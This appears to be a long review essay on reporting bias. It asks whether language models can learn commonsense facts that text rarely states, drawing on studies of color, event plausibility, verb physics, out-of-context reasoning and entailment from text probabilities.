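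Saba's argument depends on the fifth hypothesis, because it concerns knowledge that text leaves out altogether. Gordon and Van Durme give examples such as that an object can't be in two places at once, that solid objects tend to keep their shape and color, that people do things for reasons, and that nobody can grab what is out of reach or walk through a wall. People may be born with this knowledge or acquire it by handling things before they can talk, so nobody has to tell them. Clark's universal common ground, the knowledge that people assume every adult has, would cover most of these examples. Gordon and Van Durme add facts about words that people learn along with the language and hardly ever mention, such as that what is above something isn't below it, that someone who dies is then dead, and that walking involves moving one's legs.

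They give no counts for any of this, and omissions would be hard to count. Taken literally, the hypothesis is probably false even for their own examples. People often complain that they can't be in two places at once, and a ghost story may point out that the ghost, unlike the narrator, can walk through walls. It is easier to believe a weaker version, that people state such things too seldom or too indirectly for a program like KNEXT to collect them.

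Gordon and Van Durme go further in their conclusion, writing that much general knowledge "is never alluded to in natural discourse". This is hard to reconcile with their own suggestions for working around reporting bias, which rely on sentences that take such knowledge for granted, like "Both my legs hurt." At worst, they write, the bias might set an upper bound on how much human knowledge a system can learn from text. They invite other researchers to show that it is not a real problem.

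### Do language models inherit the distortion?

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, studied this question using three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used US statistics to estimate how often about twenty things happen to a person in a lifetime, from about 660 million breaths to a one-in-229 chance of being murdered. They then had the models complete sentences such as "The person is ___" and compared the scores for each action.

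In the web counts, breathing accounted for 0.4 percent of the total for all actions and being murdered for 3.0 percent. BERT gave them 2.0 and 5.2 percent, which is proportionally a smaller gap, but RoBERTa gave them 0.8 and 7.9 percent. Overall, all three models were further from the real frequencies than the web counts were. Shwartz and Choi also had models generate text about what happened after a man turned on a faucet. Water runs or flows in four of the nine continuations they list, while one of GPT-2's says "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere".

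The real frequencies of actions are a strange standard for this test, though. A text that matched them would be tedious, with nearly nine tenths of its verbs devoted to thinking, breathing and blinking. Color makes a fairer test, because one can ask what color a thing usually is regardless of how often people mention it.

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colors. They sorted the objects into those with one typical color, such as carrots, those with a few, such as apples, and those that can be any color, such as shirts. In Google's collection of digitized books, a color word accompanied 5.6 percent of mentions of objects with one typical color and 20.3 percent of mentions of objects that can be any color, as one would expect from Grice. When writers give the color of a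 banana, it is often because the banana isn't yellow. "Green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

Paik and colleagues then gave 14 text-only models prompts such as "Most bananas are ___". The models' rankings of the colors had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the counts from books, but only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's judgments. For objects with one typical color, choosing the color that appeared most often beside the object in books was right 43.9 percent of the time, and the best model was right 42.9 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that training on text alone limits how well a system can understand language. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the tests to shape, material and size, and found that larger models did no better.

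Most of these models had only a few hundred million parameters. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the color test on much larger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They used the prompt "It is known that most bananas have the color", sometimes preceded by five solved examples. With the examples, the results for objects with one typical color were as follows (the sizes of the GPT-3 models are outside estimates):

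| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correct color | Correlation with people | Correlation with counts from books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 0.35 | 19.7% | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 | 32.3% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 | 53.5% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 | 82.3% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| PaLM | 8 | 53.0% | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| PaLM | 62 | 73.2% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| PaLM | 540 | 80.8% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

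The smaller models resembled the books more than people, while the largest were closer to people. Most of the remaining errors were debatable. Liu and colleagues discuss ten errors by the largest PaLM and count only one, a red picnic basket, as a clear mistake.

The limit that Paik and colleagues inferred from small models was not a limit on learning from text, at least for color. But this result doesn't carry over to everything. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that image captions leave out details such as counts and positions, and that just adding more captions doesn't make up for the missing details.

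### Why a model can write "green banana" and answer "yellow"

A language model learns how probable each word is in a given context, and people mention colors in more than one kind of context. Sometimes they mention a color in passing ("she put a green banana in her bag"), and sometimes they say what color a thing normally is ("most bananas are yellow"). A simple count adds these together:

P(green) = P(passing) × P(green | passing) + P(general) × P(green | general)

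Suppose that 99 percent of the places where a text gives a banana's color are passing remarks. Suppose also that 81 percent of those say "green" and the rest "yellow", which is about the ratio that Paik and colleagues found in books. In the other 1 percent, where the writer is making a general statement, let 5 percent say "green" and 95 percent "yellow". Then:

P(green) = 0.99 × 0.81 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.80

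Someone who only counts how often each color appears with "banana" in text will conclude that bananas are green. A model that distinguishes between a story and a general statement will give "green" a high probability in the story and "yellow" a probability of 0.95 after "most bananas are". Both predictions are correct because they match what people write. We therefore can't infer from the frequency of "green banana" how the model will answer a question about bananas, and that answer is closer to what we would call a belief.

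The same applies to the test with "The person is ___". People seldom write that a person is breathing unless there is some doubt about it, so a low score for "breathing" may only show that the model predicts text well.

However, models have to learn to keep the contexts apart. The small models also saw the word "most" in some of their prompts, and they still followed the counts. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned how "most" affects a sentence, and that writers may rarely use it with unusual colors. Without the five solved examples, the largest PaLM got 53.0 percent of the single-color objects right, compared with 80.8 percent with them, which fits this explanation. Five examples can't have taught it the colors of nearly 200 objects, but they could have made clear that the question was about ordinary colors.

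Liu and colleagues also say that the large models may have memorized longer passages resembling the prompt. If so, the models generalized less than it seems, but the corpus must have contained the supposedly unstated facts.

### Unlikely events and impossible ones

Reporting bias should also make it harder to learn which events are likely. People report unusual events eagerly, but outside fiction they have few occasions to report impossible ones. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models with up to 30 billion parameters on pairs of sentences that use the same words in a different order. In some pairs, one sentence described an impossible event:

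*The teacher bought the laptop.*
*The laptop bought the teacher.*

In others, it described an event that was only unlikely:

*The nanny tutored the boy.*
*The boy tutored the nanny.*

For the first kind of pair, the models gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability 93 to 98 percent of the time, and people's ratings were always right. For the second kind, the models were right 74 to 84 percent of the time and people 95 percent. Most of the models, for instance, gave a higher probability to a tour guide chasing a lion than to a lion chasing a tour guide. Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one possible reason for the gap, since a corpus describes too many unlikely events and almost no impossible ones.

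But the probability of a sentence depends on more than plausibility, including how common its words are and how long it is. When people rated the sentences about teachers and laptops, a high rating for one version tended to go with a low rating for the other, whereas the models' scores for the two versions rose and fell together because they contain the same words. Replacing words with near-synonyms ("The instructor purchased the computer") hardly affected people's ratings but changed the models' scores considerably.

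Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, exploited this weakness. They compared an unlikely event described with an out-of-place word ("the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer") to an impossible one described with a word that suits the topic ("by the brake"). All 35 models they tested, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, scored the impossible sentence higher at least half of the time. Larger models were often worse than smaller ones. These results count against the idea that models score impossible events low because the corpus lacks them. The corpus surely has very few descriptions of a brake issuing a parking ticket, but it often mentions brakes near cars.

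If sentence probability is a poor measure of what a model has learned about the world, researchers can look inside the model instead. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of sentences from *Shades of Zero* (2025) that differ in whether the event is probable, improbable, impossible or nonsensical, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday. All four kinds of sentence are about equally common in text, so frequency alone can't distinguish them.

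A model represents each sentence it processes as a long list of numbers. Lepori and colleagues recorded this list at the final period of each sentence, subtracted one list from the other within each pair, and averaged the differences. The average gives a direction that leads, for example, from impossible events toward probable ones. They classified a new pair by checking which sentence lay further along that direction.

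In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method sorted new sentences at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. It also did better on misleading pairs from the collection where Michaelov and colleagues got their English sentences. So the models had learned more from text about what can happen than their sentence probabilities show. The researchers needed labeled examples to find the direction, and they have only preliminary evidence that the models use it when producing text.

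### Knowing and using

More recent models still reflect frequencies in text. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested models on entailment, where one sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. The models made more mistakes when word frequency pointed to the wrong answer, and models with extra training on this kind of task depended on frequency even more. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) found that imbalances in the training text made biased outputs about color more likely in four Llama and Qwen models. But the imbalances predicted these outputs only weakly, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

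A study of newer chat models comes closer to Gordon and Van Durme's fifth hypothesis. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests, each bound to fail for an obvious reason, and hid that reason among prices, distances and schedules. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon and buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Hardly anyone would write down why these plans fail.

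Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, pointing out the problem and declining to go along with the plan in 54.8 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 percent, and the weakest model in 8.8 percent. These figures don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use, because the researchers kept rewriting the requests until a strong model failed and then selected the ones it had failed on.

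The failures don't show that the models lacked the knowledge either. Some models often noticed the problem and helped anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44 percent of the requests. When Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying fact in such cases, without the distracting task, the models could often supply it. They conclude that the models have the relevant common sense but fail to apply it. But that follow-up covered cases in which a model had already noticed the problem. Opus 4.7 carried out 31 percent of the requests without objecting, and for those it is less clear whether it lacked the fact or just didn't use it.

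## Can unstated facts be inferred from the traces they leave in text?

"Both my legs hurt" is a complaint about pain, but it would be an odd thing to say if people didn't normally have two legs. Gordon and Van Durme describe four kinds of sentence that give away common knowledge in this way:

| Construction | Example | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "I forgot the money to buy groceries." | People use money to buy things |
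| Disappointed expectation | "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break." | Dropped glasses often break |
| Implicit denial | "The tree had no branches." | Trees usually have branches |
| Passing reference | "the man I met yesterday" | People sometimes meet men |

A denial suggests what readers would otherwise assume, because writers seldom deny things nobody would have assumed, such as that a tree has wheels. Other descriptions reveal less. For example, "Molly handed me a blue pencil" implies only that pencils aren't always blue. Passing references may reflect ordinary life better than outright assertions do, although the phrase "plane that crashed" is still more common in text than "plane that landed".

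A program that lacks information about what is normal can also misinterpret what is unusual. Gordon's *Inferential Commonsense Knowledge from Text* gives the example of the quiz program Watson, which had to name the anatomical oddity of the gymnast George Eyser on Jeopardy. It answered "What is a leg?" Watson had linked Eyser to a leg but had not identified the oddity, which was that the leg was missing.

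### From sentences to general claims

Lenhart Schubert's group at the University of Rochester developed KNEXT, the program that produced some of the counts in the previous section. KNEXT parses a sentence, translates its phrases into logic starting with the smallest, and replaces particular people and things with the kinds they belong to. From the sentence about Molly, it might derive that a person may hand a pencil to a person. It states everything it learns as a possibility, as in "Persons may want to be rid of a dictator".

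In *Open Knowledge Extraction through Compositional Language Processing*, Van Durme and Schubert report that KNEXT can extract large numbers of claims of reasonable quality from web text. But the claims are only about what may be true, which is a weak standard. KNEXT extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. It also extracted the claims that pigs may fly, from the idiom, and that lies may be true, from repeated mentions of the film *True Lies*. Errors like these help explain why repetition was a poor guide to a claim's quality. Gordon and Van Durme suggest giving more weight to claims that appear in different constructions, since a song lyric copied across the web is only one piece of evidence.

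Sentences about disappointed expectations can show more than what may happen. Gordon and Schubert (2011), in *Discovering Commonsense Entailment Rules Implicit in Sentences*, used them to learn if-then rules, such as that a person who crashes her car may be hurt. In *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies* (2012), they studied how often things happen. People tend to state a frequency outright when it is surprising, as when clashes between students and security forces occur "almost daily", so Gordon and Schubert also searched for complaints like "Bob hasn't slept in two days". Hardly anyone complains of not having slept for two hours, so this complaint suggests that people normally sleep at least once a day.

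Because people exaggerate, the program starts from the shorter interval and moves to a longer one only if that has at least two thirds as many matches. If it finds 60 complaints about not sleeping for days and 20 about not sleeping for weeks, the longer interval falls short of the 40 it needs, so the program chooses "daily". It does the same with explicit frequencies ("every week") and, in the opposite direction, with mentions of the last or next occasion ("I took a shower yesterday"). It then combines the two best-supported answers.

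Two judges rated 200 of the results from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). Their average ratings were 2.45 and 2.46, about halfway between leaning toward agreement and being unsure. A program that answered "daily" every time averaged 3.06 and 3.51. Of 100 activities the method had classed as not regular, the judges thought about 30 could reasonably count as regular. These results are modest, but they come from a few hand-written patterns.

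### Sizes and weights from verbs

Few people write that a house is bigger than a person, but many write that someone entered a house, which implies it. Forbes and Choi (2017), in *Verb Physics*, used such implications of verbs to infer which of two things is larger, heavier, stronger, more rigid or faster. One of their examples, which is close to the standard Winograd schema, is that if Shanice could fit the trophy into the suitcase, the trophy must be smaller.

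They took 100 common verbs, divided their uses into 813 patterns such as "x threw y", and collected 3,656 pairs of objects that occur together in these patterns in a large corpus of English books. Crowdworkers judged how the two things in each pattern or pair usually compare. The program received a small share of the judgments and had to predict others.

It did this by linking patterns to pairs. If the corpus often describes people throwing basketballs, the program links "x threw y" to the pair of person and basketball. Each link favors the same answer for the pattern and the pair, such as that the first thing is larger. If the program already knows that people are larger than basketballs, that one link gives a probability of about 70 percent that throwers are larger than what they throw. A second link to a pair whose relative size it knows, such as person and stone, raises the probability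 to about 90 percent. The program can then infer that people are probably larger than another object they throw, even if nobody has given it that object's size. Further links connect similar verbs, similar objects and related properties such as size and weight.

For each task, the program had 5 percent of the judgments of the kind it was predicting, and either 5 or 20 percent of the other kind. Its accuracy on the test set, averaged over the five properties, was as follows:

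| | Verb patterns | Object pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 44% | 51% |
| Classifier using word lists only | 66% | 66% |
| Linked program, 5% of the other kind | 65% | 66% |
| Linked program, 20% of the other kind | 75% | 70% |

The links helped only when the program had more human judgments to spread, so this isn't learning from text alone. The second row may matter more for Saba's argument. That classifier used GloVe, the lists of numbers in which "winner" is close to "trophy", and GloVe is built only from which words occur near each other. After training on 5 percent of the answers, the classifier correctly identified the larger of two objects 71 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for always giving the most common answer. So these lists contain some information about size.

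Some verbs leave conflicting traces of how things compare in weight or speed. When Forbes and Choi asked crowdworkers about stopping one thing with another, two thought of stopping a car with a brake, which is lighter than the car, and a third thought of stopping a fly with a jar, which is heavier than the fly. Similarly, someone who catches a runner is faster than the runner, but a baseball moves faster than the person who catches it.

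### Estimating what nobody observes

A latent variable is one that affects the data without appearing in it. Statisticians can estimate it by finding the value that makes the data most probable.

Take Bar-Hillel's playpen, and suppose that nobody has ever written down how big playpens are. To keep the example small, let there be only two possibilities: they are big enough for a child, or they are the size of a lunchbox. Suppose that when people mention what is in a playpen, it is a child half of the time if playpens are big, and 5 percent of the time if they are small (people make jokes and mistakes). A corpus contains four such sentences, and three mention a child. Then:

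P(sentences | big) = 0.5³ × 0.5 = 0.0625  
P(sentences | small) = 0.05³ × 0.95 ≈ 0.00012

If a model gives "big" the probability w, the probability it gives to the four sentences is:

P(sentences) = w × 0.0625 + (1 − w) × 0.00012

When w is 0.5, this is about 0.031, and when w is 0.99, it is about 0.062. Training that makes the text more probable therefore pushes w up, even though no sentence gives a size. A reader who started with no opinion would end up favoring "big" by more than 500 to 1. Anyone who also knows that toy boxes are no bigger than children can work out that a toy box would fit in a playpen, even if no one has written about one being there.

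A language model has no number labeled w. Its developers train it only to predict words, and researchers need experiments to find out whether it forms anything that serves the same function as w.

### City 50337

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran such experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on documents that each gave a small clue to a hidden fact. In one task, a document might give the distance from Santiago to "City 50337" as 11,800 kilometers. Each hidden city had about 5,000 documents, which mentioned only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away from it. The researchers also added errors of up to 200 kilometers to the distances. They then asked the models to identify City 50337, which was Paris, though no document said so.

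There were five tasks. The results below are for GPT-3.5:

| Task | What one document gave | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction | Which city it is | Right name 56 percent of the time |
| Functions | One input and its output | The rule, such as x + 14 | Could write most simple rules, but struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no name for the rule | Which two of five rules were in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
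| Coins | One coin flip | How biased the coin is | Often right about the direction of the bias, but couldn't tell biased coins from fair ones |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden zeros and ones is odd | Each hidden value | Gave the right value a probability of 80 percent on average |

The models answered without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks the researchers gave it (they left out the functions task because of the cost). When they put up to 200 of the documents into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it on them, it failed to identify the cities. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 had apparently combined the clues during training rather than when answering the question.

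In one test, a model had to say whether a coin came up heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. Even an ideal statistician would need at least 122 flips to get this right nine times out of ten. Every model favored 80 percent, but those trained on flips of the 80 percent coin favored it more strongly. Treutlein and colleagues could use this difference to correctly classify 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

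The failures were uneven. GPT-3.5 could state the rule x − 1 about 65 percent of the time but never x + 5, for which it often gave x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. Yet it handled rules like x + 883. The models also overestimated the bias of a coin that landed heads 80 percent of the time, putting it above 90 percent. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 models answered Istanbul, even with clues that included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers therefore used only large, famous cities in the main experiment.

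The models also had a lot of help. Every prompt in the locations task explained that a GPS company had given codes to real cities. More importantly, the models had already learned about Paris from ordinary text, including roughly where it is and what people eat there. They only had to infer that a new code referred to a familiar city.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found signs of this inside a smaller model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. When they fine-tuned only a single layer, it learned to add almost the same direction to the model's activations every time, whatever the text was about. The model could also answer questions about the hidden city or function when they trained just one such direction from scratch and added it wherever the code name appeared. They tentatively suggest that the model already represents the concept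 and that training finds a direction pointing to it. But when they fine-tuned all the layers, as is usual, the model failed almost completely on the questions about cities and functions.

Other researchers have also found models that learned things no document stated. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Jan Betley and colleagues later trained a model to give 19th-century bird names, and it began to behave in general as though it were living in that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites older work in which models learned more from sources that agreed with the rest of their training data than from sources that contradicted it. In both cases, though, the models could draw on concepts from earlier training.

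### Taking the direct evidence away

A stricter test is to train a model without direct evidence from the start and see what it learns from the rest. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, did this with chess, where a player whose king is under attack (in check) has to deal with the attack. They trained models on games without checks, then tested them on positions with a check. When only legal replies were considered, the models' first choice matched the move actually played in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models trained on ordinary games.

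That could reflect a general sense of good moves, so they also used pairs of positions in which the same piece could make the same two moves if check were ignored. One of the moves is legal in the first position and the other in the second. A model that ignored the board would never get both right. The largest model got both right in 78 percent of pairs, and models trained on ordinary games did so in 93 to 97 percent.

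Games without checks still contain indirect evidence of the rule, because players whose king is safe also avoid moving it into danger. In a related experiment, Marosi and Antal withheld training on positions where avoiding such moves matters, and their estimate of how much was learned about check from the rest of the games fell by 63 percent. Withholding training on random sets of positions lowered the estimate by 33 or 19 percent.

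Indirect evidence still left a large gap. When a knight gave check in chess, the smallest model put only 57 percent of its probability on legal moves, and about 3,000 examples raised this to 90 percent. Models of chemical notation did far worse. In this notation, a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes, and a model that was never trained to predict these digits gave the right one a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps with the digits restored raised it to 0.36, which suggests the model had picked up much of what it needed but had not learned to write it.

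Direct evidence is harder to rule out for facts about the world. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. It got 20.5 percent right. For each fact it had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both things it linked, along with sentences that mentioned only one of them if that one was fairly rare. They then trained a new model, which got 17.3 percent right. The new model got some facts right that the first had not, and still knew roughly 60 percent of those the first had learned. It may have inferred some of them from related facts or favored common answers, and the search may have missed some mentions.

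Sindlinger and colleagues tested four points of English grammar by removing the sentences that showed each pattern from the training text. For three of them, this lowered the larger models' performance to chance or below. The earlier studies they review had conflicting results. In one, models learned to accept phrases like "a beautiful five days" without having seen any, apparently from related constructions. In another, models couldn't work out how to use a made-up word unless they had seen it in the relevant kind of sentence.

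### Which facts leave traces?

Saba's line "You cannot model what is not there" is true only if "there" includes everything that affects how people write, and not just what they have written down. The models inferred that City 50337 was Paris even though this was never stated in their training text.

The knowledge that people need to understand ordinary sentences usually affects how they write. For example, they complain about parcels that are too big for the letterbox. Even the trophy sentence gives a little evidence for the fact about containers that hearers need to understand it. A learner who can't yet tell what "it" refers to may not be able to use that sentence, but can start with easier ones, like the parcel complaint.

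Facts without exceptions leave a different trace. Glasses sometimes survive a fall, so people have occasion to write "but it didn't break". Nobody has ever been in two places at once, so there is no such exception to report. Alibis in detective stories still depend on this fact, because a suspect's dinner in Leeds clears him only if he couldn't also have been at the scene of the crime. KNEXT would miss this because it works one sentence at a time. Learning the fact would help a language model predict how the detective responds.

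Other facts probably leave no trace. Perhaps most people put their right shoe on before their left, but they would write much the same things if they put the left on first, and it is hard to think of a pronoun whose meaning depends on the order.

Text may also show which of two things is bigger without showing by how much, just as GPT-3.5 could tell that a rule added a small number but not that the number was 5. For the trophy and the suitcase, knowing which is bigger is enough. Facts about things that people seldom write about are harder to infer. A rare tool may appear in too few sentences to correct what a model has learned about more common tools. The model may then treat it as the most similar tool it knows, much as GPT-3.5 mistook Ankara for Istanbul.

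## Does the habit of not stating the obvious itself reveal meaning?

Gordon and Van Durme looked for unstated knowledge in particular constructions. A more general idea is that what people don't write is itself evidence. If speakers avoid saying what already follows from their earlier sentences, a learner could learn which sentences follow from others by noticing which ones never appear. Researchers developed this idea in reply to an objection that goes further than Saba's.

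### The octopus and the bear

Saba's view is that text lacks certain facts. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, however much text it has. They define form as whatever one can observe of language itself, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, ultimately what the speaker intends to get across. A corpus contains only forms, so adding the missing facts to it would only add more forms.

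Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, use the cable to exchange messages. The octopus has never seen land, but it becomes good at predicting the replies, and eventually it cuts the cable and takes the place of one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, and when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it replies "Cool idea, great job!" without being found out. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what "bear" or "sticks" refer to. When Bender and Koller sent a similar plea to GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

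In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a system that trains on all the Java programs on GitHub without seeing any of them run. They argue that it could never learn what a program does. Colleagues objected that programmers also write tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that tests give the system partial access to meaning, but only if its developers have equipped it to recognize them.

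Which sentences people put together depends partly on what the sentences mean. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, give the example of someone who says "I have two cats." The speaker could naturally continue with "One is orange", but is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which would contradict the first sentence, or "I have a cat", which would tell the listener nothing new.

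None of this would show the octopus what a cat looks like. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) holds that text contains the relations among words but not what the words stand for. Those relations may still be enough for Saba's purposes. To work out that "it" refers to the trophy, a system has to connect two expressions, but it doesn't need to be able to identify an actual trophy.

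### Learning from silence

Peot and Shachter (1998), in *Learning From What You Don't Observe*, applied a similar idea to programs that diagnose illness. If a doctor asks a patient what is bothering him and he mentions only a rash, the doctor can infer that he probably doesn't have severe chest pain, because he would have mentioned it. Diagnostic programs usually treated an unreported symptom as unknown.

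Let P be the probability that patients mention a symptom if they have it, and let B be how many times likelier they are to mention it when they have it than when they don't. If a patient says nothing about the symptom, the odds that he has it change by this factor:

B(1 − P) / (B − P)

With P at 0.95 and B at 5, the factor is about 0.06, so the odds fall to about a sixteenth of what they were. If P is close to zero, the factor is close to 1, and the doctor learns almost nothing from the patient's silence.

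Silence about a problem is also stronger evidence of its absence when the problem is severe. In one of Peot and Shachter's examples, the chance of a heart attack falls from 1 percent to 0.18 percent when a patient reports a rash and doesn't mention chest pain. The chance of a rash falls only from 1 percent to 0.4 percent when a patient reports chest pain and doesn't mention a rash. Peot and Shachter compare this reasoning to what listeners do under Grice's maxims.

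People leave a statement unsaid when it is false, but also when it is obvious. A patient without chest pain doesn't mention any, and he also doesn't mention having a chest, since everybody has one. A system that learns from what people leave unsaid has to distinguish these two cases.

### What honest speakers give away

In 2022, William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved that the probabilities of texts can reveal entailment. They began with an artificial speaker who is honest but otherwise careless. This "uniformly truthful speaker" chooses each sentence at random from all those that are true, giving each the same chance. If p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y, then for such speakers:

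x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx)

Suppose a speaker is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two. The speaker can choose only from three sentences and a symbol $, which ends the text and always counts as true.

| Number of cats | What the speaker can truthfully say | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "no cats", $ | 1/2 |
| 1 | "at least one", $ | 1/2 |
| 2 | "at least one", "at least two", $ | 1/3 |

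Only a speaker with two cats can say "at least two". The probability of having two cats is 1/3, and each sentence then has a probability of 1/3, so:

p("at least two", "at least one") = 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27  
p("at least two", "at least two") = 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27

The two are equal, so "at least two" entails "at least one". In the other direction they differ:

p("at least one", "at least two") = 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27  
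p("at least one", "at least one") = 1/3 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3) = 13/108

The second figure is more than three times the first because a speaker with one cat can say "at least one" twice but can't follow "at least one" with "at least two". A contradiction also fails the test, since the probability of "no cats" followed by "at least one" is zero, while that of "no cats" twice is 1/12.

A learner with these probabilities could find out which sentences follow from which without learning how many cats anyone had. This speaker doesn't avoid stating the obvious. The result depends only on the speaker's honesty, so in principle text can reveal entailment even if people state the obvious all the time.

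### A speaker who avoids the obvious

Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random, so Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also studied what they call a Gricean speaker, who weighs how much a sentence would tell the listener against the cost of saying it. After saying x, in a situation w, this speaker says y with a probability proportional to:

exp(α × information(y | x, w) − cost(y))

The number α sets how much the speaker cares about being informative. A sentence that already follows from x carries no information, and a false one carries a negative amount. For these speakers the rule becomes:

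x entails y exactly when p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The left side compares how often a speaker who has said x goes on to say y with how often the speaker stops there. The right side makes the same comparison for a speaker who has said y and might repeat it. If x entails y, adding y after x is exactly as pointless as repeating y, so the two sides match.

For example, suppose that people repeat "I have a cat" one fiftieth as often as they say it once and stop. If they also follow "I have two cats" with "I have a cat" one fiftieth as often as they stop, then by this test "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". "One is orange" would follow "I have two cats" more often, relative to stopping, than it follows itself, because it adds information, so the test would not count it as entailed.

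The proof had a gap, which its authors acknowledged in a correction. According to Merrill and colleagues, a pair can also pass the test if the second sentence nearly contradicts the first, as when "He is 99 years old" is followed by "He ran a marathon this morning". Speakers can seldom say this truthfully, but they would be eager to say it if they could. Averaged over all situations, the second sentence can therefore be as likely as one that states the obvious, so for some rare pairs the test cannot tell an obvious sentence from one that is almost certainly false.

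Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also proved a more general result that doesn't depend on a particular kind of speaker. Suppose two accounts of what a language's sentences mean disagree about which sentences entail which. If some text is always more probable under one account than under the other, the probabilities of texts determine which account is correct. This complements the earlier argument about facts that leave no trace. However, the proof doesn't provide a method for working out entailment from the probabilities, or guarantee that a computer could carry one out.

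### How much text would it take?

All these results assume the learner knows the exact probabilities. A learner that has to estimate them by counting needs to see each pair of sentences several times, and longer sentences are much rarer. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated that for four-word sentences a corpus would need about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Each additional word multiplies the requirement by about 21. For ten-word sentences the corpus would need about 10¹⁷ sentences, or ten million times as much text as GPT-3 had.

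Saba's complaint about forty million sentences is partly right here, because counting whole texts is hopeless. But a language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, which should reduce the amount of text it needs. In a simulation with three situations and seven possible sentences, even a model that predicted each sentence from the previous two was better than counts of whole texts at distinguishing entailing pairs from the rest.

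But the test for Gricean speakers uses p(yy), the probability of saying the same thing twice. People rarely do this, so training penalizes a model only slightly for estimating that probability badly. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen therefore doubted that ordinary training would make the test reliable.

Other experiments support both the hope and the doubt. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on speech to children, in which a thing in the surroundings and the word that names it had separate symbols. At first, the models learned to connect the two roughly in line with how often they occurred together, but later improvements did not follow these counts. An LSTM, an older type of network, kept following the counts and hardly improved.

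Learning what follows from a sentence can still take a lot of text. Someone who hears "She can't afford a bicycle, not to mention a car" can infer that cars cost more than bicycles. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reports that models with about 400 million parameters can learn the meaning of constructions like this, but they learn it much later in training than the grammar. Smaller models, and models trained on about as much language as a person encounters, did clearly worse.

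### The test on real models

In 2024, Merrill and colleagues tried the test for Gricean speakers on 12 language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. They used four large collections of sentence pairs that people had labeled for entailment, and some simpler pairs that they generated themselves. For each pair they computed the logarithm of the left side of the rule minus the logarithm of the right:

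score = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

Entailing pairs should score about zero and other pairs should score higher.

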